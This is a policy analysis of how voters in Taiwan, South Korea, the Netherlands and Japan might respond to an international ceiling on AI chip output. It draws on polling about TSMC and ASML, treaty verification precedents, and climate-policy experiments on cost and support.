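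American opinion on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran supports this reply. A Washington Post and ABC News poll that July described a deal that would lift sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, with international inspectors monitoring it. 56% of respondents supported the deal, although 64% were not confident that it would keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Many people evidently backed an agreement they thought might fail.

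Pew asked about the same agreement that week without describing its terms. Among people who had heard of it, 38% approved and 48% disapproved. The two polls also differed in that Pew left out people who had not heard of the deal. But the contrast suggests that a government has to mention inspections when it presents a limit, and that voters who know only that their government has made a deal with a distrusted country may well oppose it.

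People also deal with those they distrust when they benefit from it. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (2026) reports that in Public First's June survey, which included Japan but not the other three places, 19% of people outside the United States said they did not trust an American AI model. Most of them were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. But a chatbot is useful straight away, whereas people would have to accept a loss before they saw any benefit from a limit on AI chips.

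Inspections can show whether a country is keeping to an agreement, but they can't stop a partner from leaving it. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits in its nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018 after a change of president. The Dutch distrust Washington on AI by 56% to 35%, so this may worry them more than secret factories in China. An agreement that lasted only until the next American election would struggle to win support in Veldhoven, where the chip-equipment maker ASML is based. A European initiative might win support more easily. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke in favour of slowing AI down in September 2026 and promised to work on AI safety with Canada, Britain and other allies, according to The News International.

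Verification would also have to apply at home. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah, and Americans monitored a plant in Votkinsk. China would presumably want a similar arrangement at chip plants in Hsinchu and Icheon. Voters who most wanted inspectors in China might also be the angriest about Chinese inspectors near TSMC's most valuable trade secrets.

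An international inspectorate could avoid this. Taiwan is not a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it already accepts international inspection of its nuclear material under an arrangement that also involves the United States. Chip inspectors would need a similar arrangement, because China would not sign an agreement that treated Taiwan as a state. The inspectors would also have to count accelerators without learning how TSMC makes them.

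## How voters see their chip industry and outside limits on it

In February 2025, more than four in five respondents to a Taiwanese poll opposed giving TSMC's newest technology to the United States. Three weeks later, another poll found Taiwanese adults evenly split over TSMC's decision to build more factories in the United States. All the polling on the chip industry covered here is Taiwanese except for one South Korean result, about a strike at Samsung, and there is none from the Netherlands or Japan. None of these pollsters asked about an agreed ceiling on output, which is different from losing technology.

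Voters may want to protect the chip industry because they care about income and jobs, because they care about national security, or because they don't want to give in to a foreign government. A government that proposes a limit on AI chips would need a different answer for each group. Compensation might satisfy voters who worry about wages. Those who worry about security would want to know that other countries still needed Taiwan's chips as much as before. Neither answer would help with voters who think the limit was Washington's idea and object to obeying.

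### Taiwan

#### Handing over technology and building factories abroad

The table covers four 2025 polls about TSMC and the United States. The results come from the Taipei Times, the Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation's *March 2025 Public Opinion Poll* (2025), TVBS News' *Taiwan public backs Morris Chang for tariff negotiations* (2025) and the technology site Dataconomy (2025).

| Pollster | Date in 2025 | Method | Question | Result |
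|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for the People | 18–21 February | Online, through Facebook advertisements; 1,042 people | Should the economics ministry let TSMC transfer its 2-nanometre process to the US if Trump presses harder? | 11% yes, 85% no |
| Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation | 10–12 March | Random telephone sample; 1,079 people | Are you pleased to see TSMC's decision to invest in the US? | 43% pleased, 44% not |
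| Broadcasting Corporation of China's survey association | Released 18 April | Not reported | Should TSMC pause its US investment until tariffs are clearer? | 57% pause, 29% proceed |
| United Daily News | Reported in September | Not reported | Are you concerned that TSMC is becoming an American company? | 50% concerned |

Lu (2025), in *Majority in Taiwan opposes TSMC tech transfer to U.S*, reports that 60.8% of respondents were strongly against the transfer. This poll has the most lopsided result, but it is also one of the least reliable. The Foundation for the People, chaired by the KMT's Johnny Chiang, recruited respondents through online advertisements. It weighted their answers by sex, age, region and education, but people who click on an advertisement for a political survey may well feel more strongly than those who don't.

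Because the question mentioned Trump making more pressing demands, the 85% who answered no may include both people who wanted to keep the technology and people who wanted to stand up to Trump.

The Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation, a separate body, interviewed people a week after Trump and TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced the extra $100 billion at the White House. Interviewers mentioned the announcement and then asked whether people were pleased. Opinions were much milder than in February. Only 16.5% were not pleased at all and 14.5% were very pleased, while more than half chose one of the two moderate answers, according to the foundation's full report in Chinese.

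Answers depended heavily on party. The foundation also asked whether the investment would help relations with the United States.

| Party supported | Pleased / not pleased | Will help relations / will not |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), in government | 63% / 25% | 83% / 13% |
| Kuomintang (KMT) | 23% / 73% | 39% / 59% |
| Taiwan People's Party | 34% / 61% | 48% / 50% |
| No party | 33% / 42% | 55% / 31% |
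| All adults | 43% / 44% | 62% / 32% |

DPP and KMT supporters differed by 40 points. Age groups differed by at most 14 points, with people aged 25 to 34 the most pleased and those aged 65 and over the least.

DPP supporters made up 37% of the March sample. If they made up the same share of the Facebook respondents in February, 85% of whom opposed the technology transfer, then at least 22% of those respondents were DPP supporters who opposed it. That would be about three in five DPP supporters. In March, 63% of DPP supporters were pleased with the investment, so many of them seem to have opposed giving away TSMC's best process but welcomed the factories.

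They may have seen a real difference between the two. TSMC had been introducing each new process in Taiwan first, so Taiwan could keep its lead even with a new plant in Arizona. Or they may have followed their party. President Lai Ching-te, who leads the DPP, held a joint press conference with Wei on 6 March, four days before the interviews began.

If party loyalty explains much of the change, an AI chip limit would win over many supporters of whichever party signed it and face strong opposition from the rest. A government would still find that difficult, because DPP supporters made up more than half of those pleased in March. Among people who support no party, more were displeased than pleased.

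#### Whether people think chips protect them

In the Foundation for the People's poll, 83.8% agreed that the chip industry was an "economic central mountain range" guarding Taiwan against Chinese military threats. The phrase refers to Taiwan's Central Mountain Range, which weakens typhoons before they reach the cities on the west coast. Fewer people, 62.5%, agreed that chips were a "silicon shield" that would lead the United States and other Western countries to intervene if China attacked, and 30.8% disagreed.

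At least 21% of respondents therefore agreed with the mountain comparison but not with the claim about military help. They may have meant that chip exports pay for weapons or that being important gives Taiwan friends, or they may have just liked the phrase.

Belief in the shield looked weaker in Academia Sinica's September 2023 telephone survey. According to the Taipei Times (2023), 47.9% of the 1,211 adults interviewed did not think TSMC would prompt American forces to help Taiwan, so at most 52% thought it would. The two surveys were more than a year apart, and Academia Sinica asked only about American forces. Still, Taiwanese politicians who talk as though everyone believes in the shield are probably exaggerating.

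In a March 2025 poll by Global Views Research, a majority said that making advanced chips in the United States would weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan’s Growing Distrust of the United States*. Academia Sinica's later surveys found respondents sharply divided. In Stanford APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*, the political economist Wen-Chin Wu says some thought investment abroad strengthened deterrence and ties with Washington, while others thought it deprived Taiwan of its leverage.

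In the Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation's March poll, taken after the announcement, 39% of respondents believed the United States would send troops if China attacked, up nine points from November 2024. In Wu's surveys, confidence in American help fell by about ten points after Trump's election, so the rise may be a partial recovery that had nothing to do with TSMC. It is still hard to reconcile with widespread alarm that the Arizona plants removed America's main reason to defend Taiwan.

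#### Resentment of American pressure

President Lai denied that the United States had forced TSMC to invest, but more than 80% of respondents in the Global Views poll thought it had. If a Taiwanese government helped write an AI chip limit, voters might likewise assume that it was following orders, even if it insisted on equal treatment and on money for the companies affected.

Taiwanese people had other reasons to resent Washington that spring. In the February poll, 88.4% rejected Trump's remark that Taiwan had "stolen" America's chip business. In April, 81.9% of respondents to a Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation poll called the new American tariffs unreasonable.

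Resentment did not make most people want to retaliate. That April, Lai announced that Taiwan would not impose retaliatory tariffs or withdraw private investment from the United States. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that 43.9% of respondents to a poll by the same foundation supported this policy and 40.8% did not. The question covered both tariffs and investment, so some who disagreed might have objected to only one.

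A pause in TSMC's investment was more popular. In the poll from the Broadcasting Corporation of China's survey association, 57% were in favour and 29% against. Jaw Shaw-kong, a prominent conservative and the association's former chairman, led that poll. Respondents may have wanted to keep the factories as leverage until the tariffs were settled, and could still have supported building them later.

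Questions about defence give better evidence that pressure itself puts people off. Wu reports that support for higher defence spending fell sharply when the question mentioned higher taxes, particularly when it also mentioned pressure from the United States. Defence spending is meant to protect Taiwan, so concern for its security alone cannot explain why American pressure made the spending less popular. Pressure could also reduce support for a chip limit, though people might react differently to a proposal about an industry.

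#### Income and jobs

None of the four polls in the table asked Taiwanese people how TSMC affects wages, jobs or tax revenue. The mountain comparison includes the word "economic", but it was part of a question about military threats. These polls can't show whether Taiwanese people value the industry mainly for security, because the questions gave them little chance to mention anything else.

Polls on the tariffs offer a little indirect evidence. In April 2025, 86.4% of respondents expected the tariffs to have a serious or moderate effect on Taiwan's economy, but only 49.4% approved of the cabinet's NT$88 billion (about $2.7 billion) response package, and 39.2% did not. Even if voters feared losses from an AI chip limit, a government that offered compensation would probably face arguments about who should get the money and how much.

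Support from the industry might help more. In the April poll in which respondents favoured a pause, 68% wanted TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, then 93, to represent Taiwan in the trade talks, and 21% were opposed. By comparison, 30% were satisfied with the choice of Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, although 42% had no opinion or would not answer. Chang was far better known, so his lead doesn't prove that people trust industry figures in general. But a limit that he or TSMC's current leaders opposed would be very hard to defend as safe for Taiwan.

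All this polling is more than a year old. It predates both the American demand to split chip production equally and the January 2026 trade agreement, so it doesn't measure opinion on either. In July 2026, the American Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) announced that TSMC would raise its planned American investment from $165 billion to $265 billion, with 12 advanced factories and packaging plants. Taiwanese voters who were undecided about the earlier plan may have made up their minds since.

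### South Korea

The South Korean poll asked about a strike at Samsung Electronics. Realmeter, a polling company, conducted it on 29 April 2026 for the Energy Economy Newspaper. According to The Financial News' *Seven in 10 people say Samsung Electronics labor union strike is inappropriate* (2026), 69.3% considered the strike inappropriate. The Financial News attributed this to concern that a strike could make the semiconductor industry less competitive.

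A strike and an AI chip limit can both stop a factory from producing chips it could sell. If people opposed the strike for that reason, they might oppose a limit too. But people also judge a strike by who is striking and what they want. Someone may think Samsung's staff are already well paid, or dislike strikes in general. A strike at Samsung would also send customers to SK Hynix and Micron, while a limit covering all three would not.

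Korean memory firms have also cut output by choice. When memory prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023, SK Hynix and later Samsung reduced production, and prices recovered. A limit could have a similar effect on prices, but voters may see it differently, mainly because the companies could end their own cuts whenever they liked.

#### Working hours and the special law

South Korea's dispute over working hours raises the question of what people would sacrifice for the chip industry. The law normally limits employees to 52 hours a week, including 12 of overtime, and chip companies want an exemption for research staff. In January 2025, when the parties negotiated a special law to support semiconductors, the Democratic Party wanted to pass it without the exemption and the conservative People Power Party objected, according to Asia Business Daily.

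The dispute was still going on in August 2026. Companies can already apply for special permission to exceed the limit, but Asia Business Daily's *Calls for Semiconductor Rule Relaxation, but Only 4 Applications Filed* reports that they filed only 62 such applications for chip research in a year and a half. This suggests that the existing rules rarely constrained companies, or that companies found the permits too troublesome to use.

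The surveys covered here have no results on the special law or the exemption, so they don't show whether voters share the parties' positions. Even a good poll on the exemption would need careful interpretation. An opponent might want to protect engineers from overwork but still want Samsung to hire more of them and make more chips, while a supporter might want South Korea to stay ahead in technology regardless of how many chips it makes.

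#### Exports to China

Polling on American pressure over exports to China is also missing. It would be the most useful of the three subjects, because economic and security motives conflict. Samsung and SK Hynix both have large memory plants in China, and American rules affect what equipment they can install there. Koreans worried about income would want the companies to keep their Chinese business, while those worried about security might accept a loss to stay close to the United States, which has troops in South Korea and a treaty to defend it.

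South Korea's defense treaty with the United States probably makes the security argument for chips weaker there than in Taiwan, which has no such treaty. Resentment of Washington might also be weaker than in the Netherlands, since most South Koreans trusted the United States to regulate AI in 2025. But people who trust the United States to regulate AI may still object to it deciding where Samsung can sell memory.

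### The Netherlands

None of the surveys covered here measures what Dutch voters think of their country's export limits on ASML, though the limits have been in the news for years. The latest dispute concerns the MATCH Act, a bill in the American Congress. IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026) explains that the bill would pressure the Netherlands to restrict maintenance and support for ASML machines already in China. The Dutch government opposes it. In April 2026 an MP from the right-wing party JA21 submitted questions about the bill's effect on ASML, and the trade minister answered them in May (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*).

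These exchanges show that the subject reached parliament, but they don't show what the public thinks. A voter might oppose the bill to protect ASML's income, which comes from servicing machines as well as selling them. Another might support it out of concern that advanced chips would strengthen China's armed forces. A voter who shared that concern might still object to American politicians making the decision.

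This last objection may be common. In 2025, most Dutch people did not trust the United States to regulate AI, and an American demand about ASML would probably reinforce that distrust. Supporters of the Party for Freedom trusted the United States more than other Dutch voters did, but many of them may also object to a foreign government giving orders to a Dutch company. Only a poll about ASML itself could show how common the objection is.

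Opinion on export controls would be a poor guide to opinion on an AI chip limit, because people who support a ban on exports to China could still be happy for ASML to grow as fast as it can elsewhere.

There is also no polling here on spending public money to keep ASML in the country. The €2.5 billion package for the Eindhoven region came to about €140 per person in the Netherlands. Some of it was for housing and transport, which residents want whether or not ASML stays, so a question about the whole package would not show how much people value the company. A pollster would do better to ask whether the government should spend a specific extra amount to stop ASML from expanding abroad.

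### Japan

Japan has spent far more public money on one new chipmaker, Rapidus, than the Netherlands committed to Eindhoven. Rapidus, founded in 2022, is building a factory in Chitose, Hokkaido, and hopes to start mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in the financial year 2027. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026) puts total state support at up to ¥2.454 trillion, or about ¥20,000 per person in Japan.

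Japan's support for Rapidus has grown quickly. *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026), from Japan's industry ministry (METI), lists maximum support of ¥70 billion for 2022, ¥260 billion for 2023 and ¥590 billion for 2024. The ¥631.5 billion that Jiji reported in April 2026 is for that year alone.

None of this shows whether Japanese voters approve of the subsidies for Rapidus, and the polling covered here does not include the company. Even if a poll found opposition to the subsidies, that would not amount to support for limits on the chip industry. Someone might oppose them because they expect Rapidus to fail or would rather spend the money on pensions, and still want Tokyo Electron to sell as many machines as possible.

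Supporters of the subsidies could also differ in their reasons. People in Hokkaido may want the jobs, while others may want Japan to have its own source of advanced chips in case a war cuts off supplies from Taiwan. Those worried about a war might be open to an AI chip limit that exempted a small national reserve of production, but those who want jobs would probably not care about the exemption unless it was large.

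Japan's controls on chip-making equipment raise the same difficulty as the Dutch ones, and no poll covered here shows what the public thinks of them. Japan followed American policy when it introduced them in 2023, so voters might see them as protection against China or as obedience to Washington. In 2025 the Japanese were much less likely than South Koreans to trust the United States to regulate AI, but they trusted China least of all. A poll that asked only about support for "export controls" would reveal little about which of these feelings was stronger.

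### Losing technology and limiting output

The 85% in the February poll is not strong evidence that Taiwanese voters would reject an AI chip limit, because agreeing to a common limit and handing over a manufacturing process have very different effects.

| Measure | Effect on the country's share of world output | Effect on its own output | How easily it could reverse the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
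| Transfer technology abroad | Likely to fall as rivals learn to use it | May fall later | Hardly at all, since rivals keep the knowledge |
| Build factories abroad | Falls if production at home grows more slowly | May stay the same | Slowly and at great expense |
| Stop exports to one country | May fall if that country develops its own suppliers | Falls unless others buy more | Quickly, but old customers may not return |
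| Accept an equal ceiling for all producers | Stays about the same | Stops growing or falls | Fairly quickly after a freeze, slowly after closures |

A Taiwanese voter who worries about Taiwan losing its chipmaking lead to Arizona could oppose a technology transfer and still support a ceiling on total chip output. The ceiling might slow chipmaking's move abroad, since companies that cannot increase total output have less reason to build new factories.

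#### What a ceiling could do to revenue

The higher prices under a ceiling could even increase revenue. Suppose a limit cuts output to a share *k* of what it would have been, and a 1% rise in price makes customers buy about ε% less. If ε stays constant, revenue changes by a factor of

*k*^(1 − 1/ε)

With a 10% cut, *k* is 0.9. If ε is 0.5, meaning customers are not very sensitive to price, revenue rises by about 11%. If ε is 1, the higher price exactly makes up for the lost sales. If ε is 2, revenue falls by about 5%.

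AI companies have been willing to pay very high prices for accelerators, so higher prices may not reduce demand much in the short run. But the extra money would not necessarily go to Taiwan or South Korea. Nvidia sells the finished accelerators, and it might keep most of the increase unless TSMC and SK Hynix could raise their own prices. Even if they raised them, the gains would go to shareholders and perhaps to existing staff, and not to a construction company that had hoped to build the next plant in Yongin.

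An equal ceiling would be especially awkward for Rapidus, which has not begun mass production. If the limit were based on current production, Japan would have hardly any right to make the most advanced processors, and its taxpayers would have paid for a factory that could not legally run at full capacity. Japan would presumably demand a quota for the factory, and Taiwan would have to accept a smaller share.

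#### Who would own Taiwan's share

TSMC's American factories make "Taiwan's share" harder to define. If an agreement set each country's quota by the current output of factories on its soil, the unfinished plants in Arizona could produce little. Taiwan would keep most of its lead, and the limit could appeal to people who fear that TSMC is becoming American. The United States would be unlikely to accept such a quota because it has just secured a promise of 12 plants.

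If the agreement gave the quota to TSMC as a company, TSMC could move part of it to Arizona. Taiwan might then make fewer chips under a ceiling than without one, because TSMC could expand in America only by cutting production in Hsinchu or Tainan. A voter who heard that the ceiling treated all producers equally would still need to know whether the government had agreed to a company quota.

#### Whether voters see the difference

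None of the polls covered here shows whether voters draw this distinction. The March poll suggests that many Taiwanese people are flexible about TSMC, since 43% were pleased with an investment that its critics called a loss of the silicon shield. But it does not show that they would be equally flexible about making fewer chips, because building a factory abroad still expands the company, while a freeze would not.

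In the same poll, however, at least 19% of adults thought the investment would help relations with the United States but were not pleased about it. They might not welcome limits on AI chips either, even if they thought the limits would reduce the risk from AI.

People may also be slow to accept the argument about shares, because they have to believe that every other producer will keep to the ceiling and think about what would have happened without the ceiling.

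A fairly simple experiment could test whether the argument works. A pollster in Taiwan could randomly divide 2,000 people into four groups and ask each about the same cut in production. Two groups would hear that only Taiwan would make the cut, and the other two that every producer would cut by the same proportion. Within each pair, one group would hear that the United States had proposed the cut, and the other that Taiwan had proposed it with Japan and South Korea.

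The pollster could then compare the 1,000 people who were told the limit would bind everyone with the 1,000 who were told it would bind only Taiwan. A difference of more than about 4.4 percentage points would be unlikely to come from sampling error. The pollster could also group the same 2,000 answers by who was said to be proposing the limit, to measure how much the proposer matters.

If support rose mainly when the limits bound all producers, Taiwanese voters would be more concerned about their country's position than about the number of chips. If it rose mainly when Taiwan proposed the limits, resentment of American pressure would be the larger obstacle, and better terms would do less to remove it. The pollster could repeat the experiment in the Netherlands with ASML's machines, in South Korea with high-bandwidth memory and in Japan with chip-making equipment.

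## How support changes when a limit has a price

Polls about AI rules almost never tell people what the rules would cost them. A government that relied on these polls might lose majority support once opponents published an estimate of lost income. Climate researchers have studied the same problem for more than a decade. In their experiments, support for an international agreement falls steadily as its cost rises, and partly recovers when more countries join.

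### AI polls that mention a sacrifice

When American pollsters mention a sacrifice, it is usually losing ground to China. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. A year earlier, a majority had preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, which is closer to the sacrifice TSMC or ASML would make under a limit.

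In the 2025 survey, a majority of these voters also wanted to keep America's lead in AI, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes the same view in a sample of 2,000. They want both safety and the lead, but choose safety when a pollster makes them pick. None of the questions mentioned wages, taxes or prices.

Support for a restriction also depends on the alternatives. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely American voters about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was safety standards, although respondents had not been told of any cost. Opponents of a limit on AI chips could likewise propose safety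 tests for AI models instead.

### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two policy packages whose features vary at random. The best-known one on international agreements appears in Bechtel and Scheve's *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012), revised and published in 2013 as *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*. YouGov ran the experiment online in summer 2012 with 2,000 people each in France, Germany and Britain and 2,500 in the United States, using samples matched to the adult population.

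An American might have seen a pair like this one:

| Feature | Agreement A | Agreement B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per household | $53 a month | $107 a month |
| Who pays | Only rich countries | Each country, in proportion to current emissions |
| Countries taking part | 20 of 192 | 160 of 192 |
| Share of world emissions covered | 40% | 80% |
| Who monitors | Own government | An independent commission |
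| Penalty if the country misses its target | None | $11 a month per household |

The experiment went through these steps:

1. A computer drew every value at random, from 2,880 possible agreements.
2. The respondent picked A or B. The researchers recorded a 1 for the chosen agreement and a 0 for the other.
3. The respondent rated each agreement from 1 to 10, according to how likely they were to vote for it in a referendum.
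4. The respondent did the same for three more pairs.

A single choice reveals little. Someone who picks B may like its 160 members or its independent commission, and may dislike the price. But 8,500 people judged eight agreements each, which makes 68,000 in all. Because chance decided every feature, the agreements that cost $107 had, on average, the same members and monitors as those that cost $53. The effect of the higher price is therefore a simple subtraction:

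share chosen at $107 − share chosen at $53

Respondents had to pick one agreement from each pair, even if they disliked both, so the overall share chosen is always 50%. A ten-point effect therefore shows how much price matters relative to the other features, not that a government with 55% support would end up with 45%. The referendum ratings are a better guide to how much support a government would have, and the features affected them in much the same way as they affected the choices.

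### What price, partners and penalties did to support

Price had the largest effect on support. Support was 10 points lower at a cost of 1% of GDP than at 0.5%, and about 25 points lower at 2%. The decline was almost a straight line, so Bechtel and Scheve could also estimate the effect of each extra 10 euros, pounds or dollars a month. The last column below converts their estimates into the support lost for each extra 1% of GDP.

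| Country | Monthly household cost at 0.5% / 1% / 2.5% of GDP | Support lost per extra 10 a month | Support lost per extra 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €28 / €56 / €141 | 2.7 points | 15 points |
| Germany | €39 / €77 / €193 | 1.9 points | 15 points |
| Britain | £15 / £30 / £75 | 6.3 points | 19 points |
| United States | $53 / $107 / $267 | 1.7 points | 18 points |

Before the experiment, the same people answered an ordinary poll question about international cooperation on emissions "even if this involves significant costs". In Germany 73% were in favour, and in the United States 51%. When they rated specific agreements with a monthly sum attached, 40% of the German ratings and 32% of the American ones were above the midpoint. Some of that gap comes from unpopular features other than price, but it suggests that a vague warning about "significant costs" lowers support much less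 than an actual figure does. Most AI polls don't include the warning.

Wider membership restored some support. Going from 20 countries to 80 added 9 points, and going to 160 added 15. *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013), a summary of the published article, instead gives about 15 points for 80 countries. The average American would have paid $80 a month more for an agreement with 160 members than for one with 20, enough to cover a cost increase of about 0.75% of GDP.

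The number of countries in the agreement mattered more to people who already wanted climate cooperation. Having 160 countries take part raised support by 20 points among them and 9 points among everyone else. The number also mattered almost twice as much to people who had returned generosity in a small game played for gift cards. Both results fit the idea that people care how many countries join because they want the agreement to work and want others to do their part.

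Support rose with the number of participating countries, separately from the share of emissions they covered. This is useful for an AI chip limit because a handful of governments could cover nearly all production. Countries without chip factories could sign while giving up little, and their signatures might still reassure voters in Taiwan or the Netherlands.

A low penalty made a climate agreement more attractive in France and Germany, but not in Britain or the United States. Medium penalties reduced support by 2 points and high ones by 5. People may have opposed severe penalties because their own households would bear them if the country missed its target. Respondents also preferred monitoring by an independent commission to monitoring by their own government, and those who cared little about climate cooperation disliked giving the job to the United Nations or Greenpeace. If people see chip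 limits the same way, a new technical inspectorate would be easier to defend than an existing body with a cause.

Jordan reports that changing these design features together turned majority rejection into majority acceptance in three of the four countries studied, and raised support from 29% to 47% in the United States. Bechtel and Scheve caution that much of the increase comes from choosing a cheap agreement, which may also achieve less.

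### Later experiments

Several researchers have since argued that voters hardly care what other countries do about the climate. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout tested this with 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (2022). Support for a national carbon tax was 53% when the country acted alone and 59% when other major economies acted too. But among people who were told that experts expected the tax to prevent only a little of the damage, other countries' participation made almost no difference. Telling voters that China has agreed to an AI chip limit may therefore do little to raise support for it if they doubt that fewer chips would make AI safer.

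The same work included a new conjoint experiment that also covered Americans. Doubling the household cost from the lowest level reduced support by 6 points, and quadrupling it reduced support by 17. In 2012, the same costs reduced support by 10 and about 25 points. The later experiment gave people more complicated choices, with detailed descriptions of other countries' policies, so the smaller drops are weak evidence that people have become more willing to pay.

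#### Japan

Japanese voters seem to care what other countries pay. In *Understanding public support for domestic contributions to global collective goods*, Beiser-McGrath, Bernauer and colleagues (2021) found that ambitious carbon prices abroad raised support for a Japanese carbon tax and low ones reduced it. Support was lower when other countries had low carbon prices than when they had no carbon tax. A country that joined a chip agreement with a generous quota might therefore annoy Japanese voters more than one that stayed out.

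Amado, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Carbon tax for cleaner-energy transition*, asked 1,500 Japanese adults to rate descriptions of a carbon tax, some with a price and some without. Stating a price of ¥3,000 or ¥10,000 a month per person reduced support compared with giving no figure, but stating a price of ¥500 increased it. People who saw no price apparently assumed one between ¥500 and ¥3,000. Stating the price can therefore raise support if it is lower than voters feared.

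#### South Korea

Kim, Kim and Suh (2024) found in *Public support for carbon tax in South Korea* that expected personal cost was also the strongest influence on South Koreans' views of the tax. *Public support for climate finance to developing countries* estimates that the average household would pay only 5,291 won ($3.87) a year for climate finance, which mainly benefits foreigners. South Koreans might pay more for an AI chip limit because it would protect them too, but the low figure is a reason not to assume they would pay much.

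#### Taiwan

*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 survey in which 45% of Taiwanese were unwilling to pay higher fuel taxes for the environment, while 87% supported subsidies for electric scooters. In the paper's own online experiment, in December 2021, 950 people compared four carbon taxes with having no tax. Each tax would halve emissions by 2050 and add NT$11,000 a year per person to electricity bills.

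The taxes differed in where the money went. The most popular scheme, which returned it through lower sales tax and payments of NT$80,000 a person, came first in 35% of rankings. The scheme that let the treasury keep the money came first in only 7%. Most people who had received no special prompt preferred no tax at all to that scheme.

The schemes that returned the money also came with forecasts of GDP growth, while the treasury scheme came with a forecast loss of 1.9%, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of refunds. Refunds also don't raise support everywhere. *Improving Social Acceptance for Carbon Taxation in South Korea* found that equal cash payments generally reduced support in South Korea.

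Half of Kuo and colleagues' respondents first imagined visiting Taiwan in 2050 and described what they saw. They were 11 to 13 points more likely than the other half to choose a given tax over no tax. A government that got voters to picture the danger from AI might likewise persuade more of them to pay, though rising temperatures are easier to picture than a loss of control over machines.

None of these experiments took place in the Netherlands. Germany and France are the nearest substitutes, but they are imperfect ones. Bulut and Samuel compared China, Germany, India and Britain in *Public support for carbon taxes varies across countries* and concluded that policy design must account for national context.

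### An illustration of the cost per household

Suppose a limit reduced Taiwan's exports of integrated circuits and ASML's sales by a tenth. This is an illustration and not a forecast. It uses the 2024 trade and company figures for the two industries, with rounded official figures for GDP and the number of households. The yearly cost per household is

*S* × *c* × *v* × (1 − *r*) / *H*

Here *S* is yearly sales, *c* is the cut, *v* is the share of lost sales that would have been income earned in the country, *r* is the share of the loss that higher prices or outside compensation offset, and *H* is the number of households. The table assumes that *v* is one half and *r* is zero.

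| Step | Taiwan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | US$165 billion | €28 billion |
| Sales lost | US$16.5 billion | €2.8 billion |
| Income lost | US$8.3 billion | €1.4 billion |
| Households | 9.4 million | 8.4 million |
| Cost per household per year | about US$880 (NT$28,000) | about €170 |
| Share of GDP | about 1% | about 0.12% |

For Taiwan this is a severe limit. TSMC's entire accelerator business brought in roughly $13 billion to $14 billion in 2024, less than the sales lost in the example. That business has since grown much larger, so a cut of the same size would now leave many accelerators in production.

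The calculation also makes several simplifying assumptions:

- TSMC and ASML do not use the spare capacity for other products, and the people who lose work do not find new jobs. If they did, the cost would be lower.
- All the lost income belongs to residents. In fact foreign investors own most of the shares in both companies and would bear part of the loss.
- Shops, builders and other local businesses lose nothing. They would, which makes the true cost higher.
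- Prices do not rise. If they rose enough to make up for half of the loss, the cost would halve. With a larger rise there might be no cost at all.
- Nobody abroad pays compensation. Payments from other countries would reduce the average cost, but payments from Taiwan's own treasury would only move it from chip workers to taxpayers.

The cost of a freeze would be the lost growth. If Taiwan's chip exports had been about to grow by 20%, the loss within a year would be twice that in the example. Voters may mind this loss less, since they would be losing income they had never received.

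Taiwan's loss of 1% of GDP is well within the range of costs that Bechtel and Scheve tested. They didn't test an agreement with no cost, but if their linear trend continued down to zero, a loss of that size would reduce support by about 17 points. The Dutch loss would reduce it by about 2 points. That loss is smaller than the lowest cost they tested, though, and the Japanese results suggest that a cost this small might not reduce support at all. At 2023 exchange rates, the Dutch loss comes to about ¥900 a month per person, between the ¥500 that raised support in Japan and the ¥3,000 that lowered it. Taiwan's loss would be about ¥3,900.

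Taiwan's loss comes to about NT$11,000 a year per person, which happens to match the extra electricity cost in the carbon tax experiment. But a government can refund the money from a carbon tax, whereas a limit on output raises none unless the government sells permits to produce. Without permit sales, the popular refunds would have no obvious source of funds, so an AI chip limit is closer to the scheme that Taiwanese respondents liked least.

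These comparisons rely on how people react to the price of climate policy, which depends partly on how they view climate change. Bechtel and Scheve found that people who favoured climate cooperation were much less sensitive to cost than those who didn't. If fewer people see AI as a serious danger than see climate change that way, a price could reduce average support for an AI chip limit in Taiwan by more than 17 points.

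### Losses that never appear on a bill

Climate policies raise the price of electricity and petrol, and the experiments describe that cost as a monthly sum. A limit on AI chips would affect most households later and less visibly, through jobs, tax revenue and share prices. One possible objection is that people would never notice a monthly cost like the one in the example, so the climate results exaggerate how much support a government would lose.

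Two Japanese experiments support this objection. Amado and colleagues found that support for a carbon tax rose when people heard that producers would pay it and fell when they heard that consumers would, even though producers can pass the tax on to consumers. In *Public support for climate adaptation aid and migrants*, 2,815 respondents were indifferent to how much aid Japan gave to countries hit by climate change. Taxpayers fund this aid only indirectly, through the national budget.

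The cost of a limit would fall first on producers such as TSMC. Many people think it is fair to charge a power company for its own pollution, but voters may not see TSMC the same way. Taiwanese voters who credit TSMC with protecting the island don't have that reason to want it to pay.

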